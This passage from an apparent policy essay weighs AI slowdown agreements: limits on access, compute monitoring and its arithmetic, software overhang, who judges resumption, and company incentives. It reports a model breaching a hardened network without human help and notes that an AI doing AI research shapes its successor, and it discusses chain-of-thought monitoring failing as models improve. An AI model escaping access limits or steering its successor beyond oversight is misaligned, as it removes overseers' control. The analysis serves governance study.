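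Another approach is to limit what AI systems control and know instead of how intelligent they are. For example, a law could keep AI away from power grids and weapons, or keep instructions for making pathogens out of training data. This would weaken premise 4 but not premise 2. A hospital or an electricity company can enforce its own permissions without knowing anything about training runs, and people still get the benefits of more intelligent systems.

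Limits on what a model knows and controls might fail if the model is capable enough to work out the missing knowledge or break into systems it was not given access to. GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardened network without human help. An AI that does AI research also shapes its successor, and that form of control is hard to take away. These limits therefore work best for models that are not much more capable than the people guarding against them, which is a reason to limit capability too.

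### Checking that the others have stopped

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles and watch the gates of a missile factory. Anthropic cites the treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about dangerous technology. But it says an AI agreement would be harder because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and electricity have many other uses, and whoever quietly continues while the others pause could take the lead.

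Anthropic also distinguishes detecting a violation from verifying that there is none. A government might detect a secret training run from a leak or a surge in power use. Verifying that a rival has stopped requires much more, because the government has to know about every place where the rival could be training.

Compute monitoring can track who buys chips, where the chips are, and how much power and cooling a site uses. It is much less useful for determining what the chips are doing, since an operator can use the same data centre to train a model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, an inspector would need access to the operator's records and some way to confirm that they were complete.

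Whether monitoring can detect a training run depends partly on the run's size. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 achieved in training. A run of 10^26 calculations would take about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A new site with that many chips would be hard to hide, but a company that already runs a million chips for its customers could use about 3% of them for the same run, which would be harder to detect.

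Better software makes the job harder every year. The table shows how many of these chips a developer would need to match the same model in 90 days, if software efficiency grew by a factor of 3 or 10 a year.

| Years from now | Software improves 3 times a year | Software improves 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 320 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 32 |

Newer chips would lower these numbers further, though some software improvements may help only in large runs. Inspectors could respond by watching smaller clusters, but they would soon be watching universities and ordinary businesses. Compute monitoring is therefore most useful for protecting an agreement in its first year or two, and for catching attempts to go well beyond today's models.

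Monitoring chips also does not detect new ideas. Under a cap on training runs, researchers can keep inventing better methods that they are not yet allowed to use at full scale. If software efficiency kept tripling each year, a two-year cap would end with an unused ninefold gain, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who had stolen the methods, could return to nearly the old trend very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, but that would be even harder to verify, because researchers can develop ideas without chips and need only a few for small experiments.

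### Who judges, and what ends it

Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's November proposal does not specify who would decide whether a developer has crossed the limit. This omission matters because the evidence will often be ambiguous, as it was when METR reviewed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outside auditors can assess only companies that let them in. A government can compel its own companies to cooperate, but rivals abroad would have little reason to trust its findings. An international body could address both problems if the United States and China joined it, but that seems unlikely any time soon. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump rejected the idea in October despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

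The judge also has to say when the limit no longer applies. Pachocki's example of a milestone for ending it is a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought. He expects the present method to get worse as models approach the 0.68–0.70 range, so the successor would replace it at about the time it fails. But in a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon.

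If this is right, a pause that lasts until someone proves safety could last for years, and commercial pressure to accept weaker proof would grow. Repeated applications make this worse. A judge who wrongly approves an unsafe model 10% of the time, and who reviews one every month, has a 72% chance of approving at least one within a year if the errors are independent. A fixed delay avoids the argument about proof, but it ends on schedule even if no one has learned anything by then. Raising the limit in small steps is a reasonable compromise, because each step would release only part of the overhang and the judge could stop if a new model behaved badly.

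### Whether a slowdown helps the least careful

A common objection is that careful developers will obey an agreement while careless ones ignore it and catch up. Anthropic shares this worry, so it insists on verification.

The damage done by developers who stay outside an agreement depends on who they are and how far behind they are. If American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, the Americans would keep their lead for about three months, judging by the best open-weight models. They might keep it longer, because followers make some of their progress by copying leaders. If copying accounts for half of a follower's progress, a pause by the leaders would halve its speed, and it would need six months to close a three-month gap.

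An agreement that included the leading Chinese developers would last longer. Developers with smaller budgets would be the next to catch up. If costs keep falling at past rates, a developer with a tenth of the richest developers' budget would need about 10 to 19 months to reach their current capability. By then, the agreement would need more members, or its original members would need to have used the time well.

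A rival that catches up to the limit only has a model as capable as those others already had. This can be dangerous if the rival has weak safeguards, but it doesn't bring a more capable successor closer until the rival passes the limit. So the objection is strong against a long pause by a few companies, but much weaker against a pause shorter than their lead. The objection also depends on careful developers staying careful without an agreement. In most of the models of AI races, developers who fear losing cut back on safety themselves.

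### Whether the leading companies gain

Critics also suspect that leading companies want limits to protect themselves from competition. The clearest grounds for this suspicion came in August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies met the US government and accepted a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public could not see the framework and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. When rules are secret, the companies that help write them can easily make the rules suit themselves.

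Whether leading companies gain from an agreement depends on the kind of limit it sets. Requirements for audits and safety documentation favour large companies, because compliance costs about the same for a company of any size. If it costs $10 million per model, it adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but doubles the cost of a $10 million one. A cap on capability favours the leaders' rivals, because only the leaders are close enough to the cap to be stopped by it, and everyone else can continue until they catch up. The complaints that slowdowns let rivals catch up and that they keep rivals out therefore partly conflict.

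Companies can still gain from the choice of how capability is measured. An unadjusted perplexity limit would hold back Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, and each company has more reason to look for faults in the other's proposal than in its own. But both have also accepted some disadvantages. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer view of its position. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing the danger of self-improvement. Six weeks is half of the three-month lead over the best open-weight model, so the delay was a sacrifice, though Anthropic chose its length and could have ended it at any time.

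An agreement could spare small developers by requiring audits only for models above a certain capability. Few small developers would build such models at first, but more would as costs fell. The agreement's members would then have to choose between auditing many small companies and raising the threshold so far that older, still dangerous models were exempt from audits.
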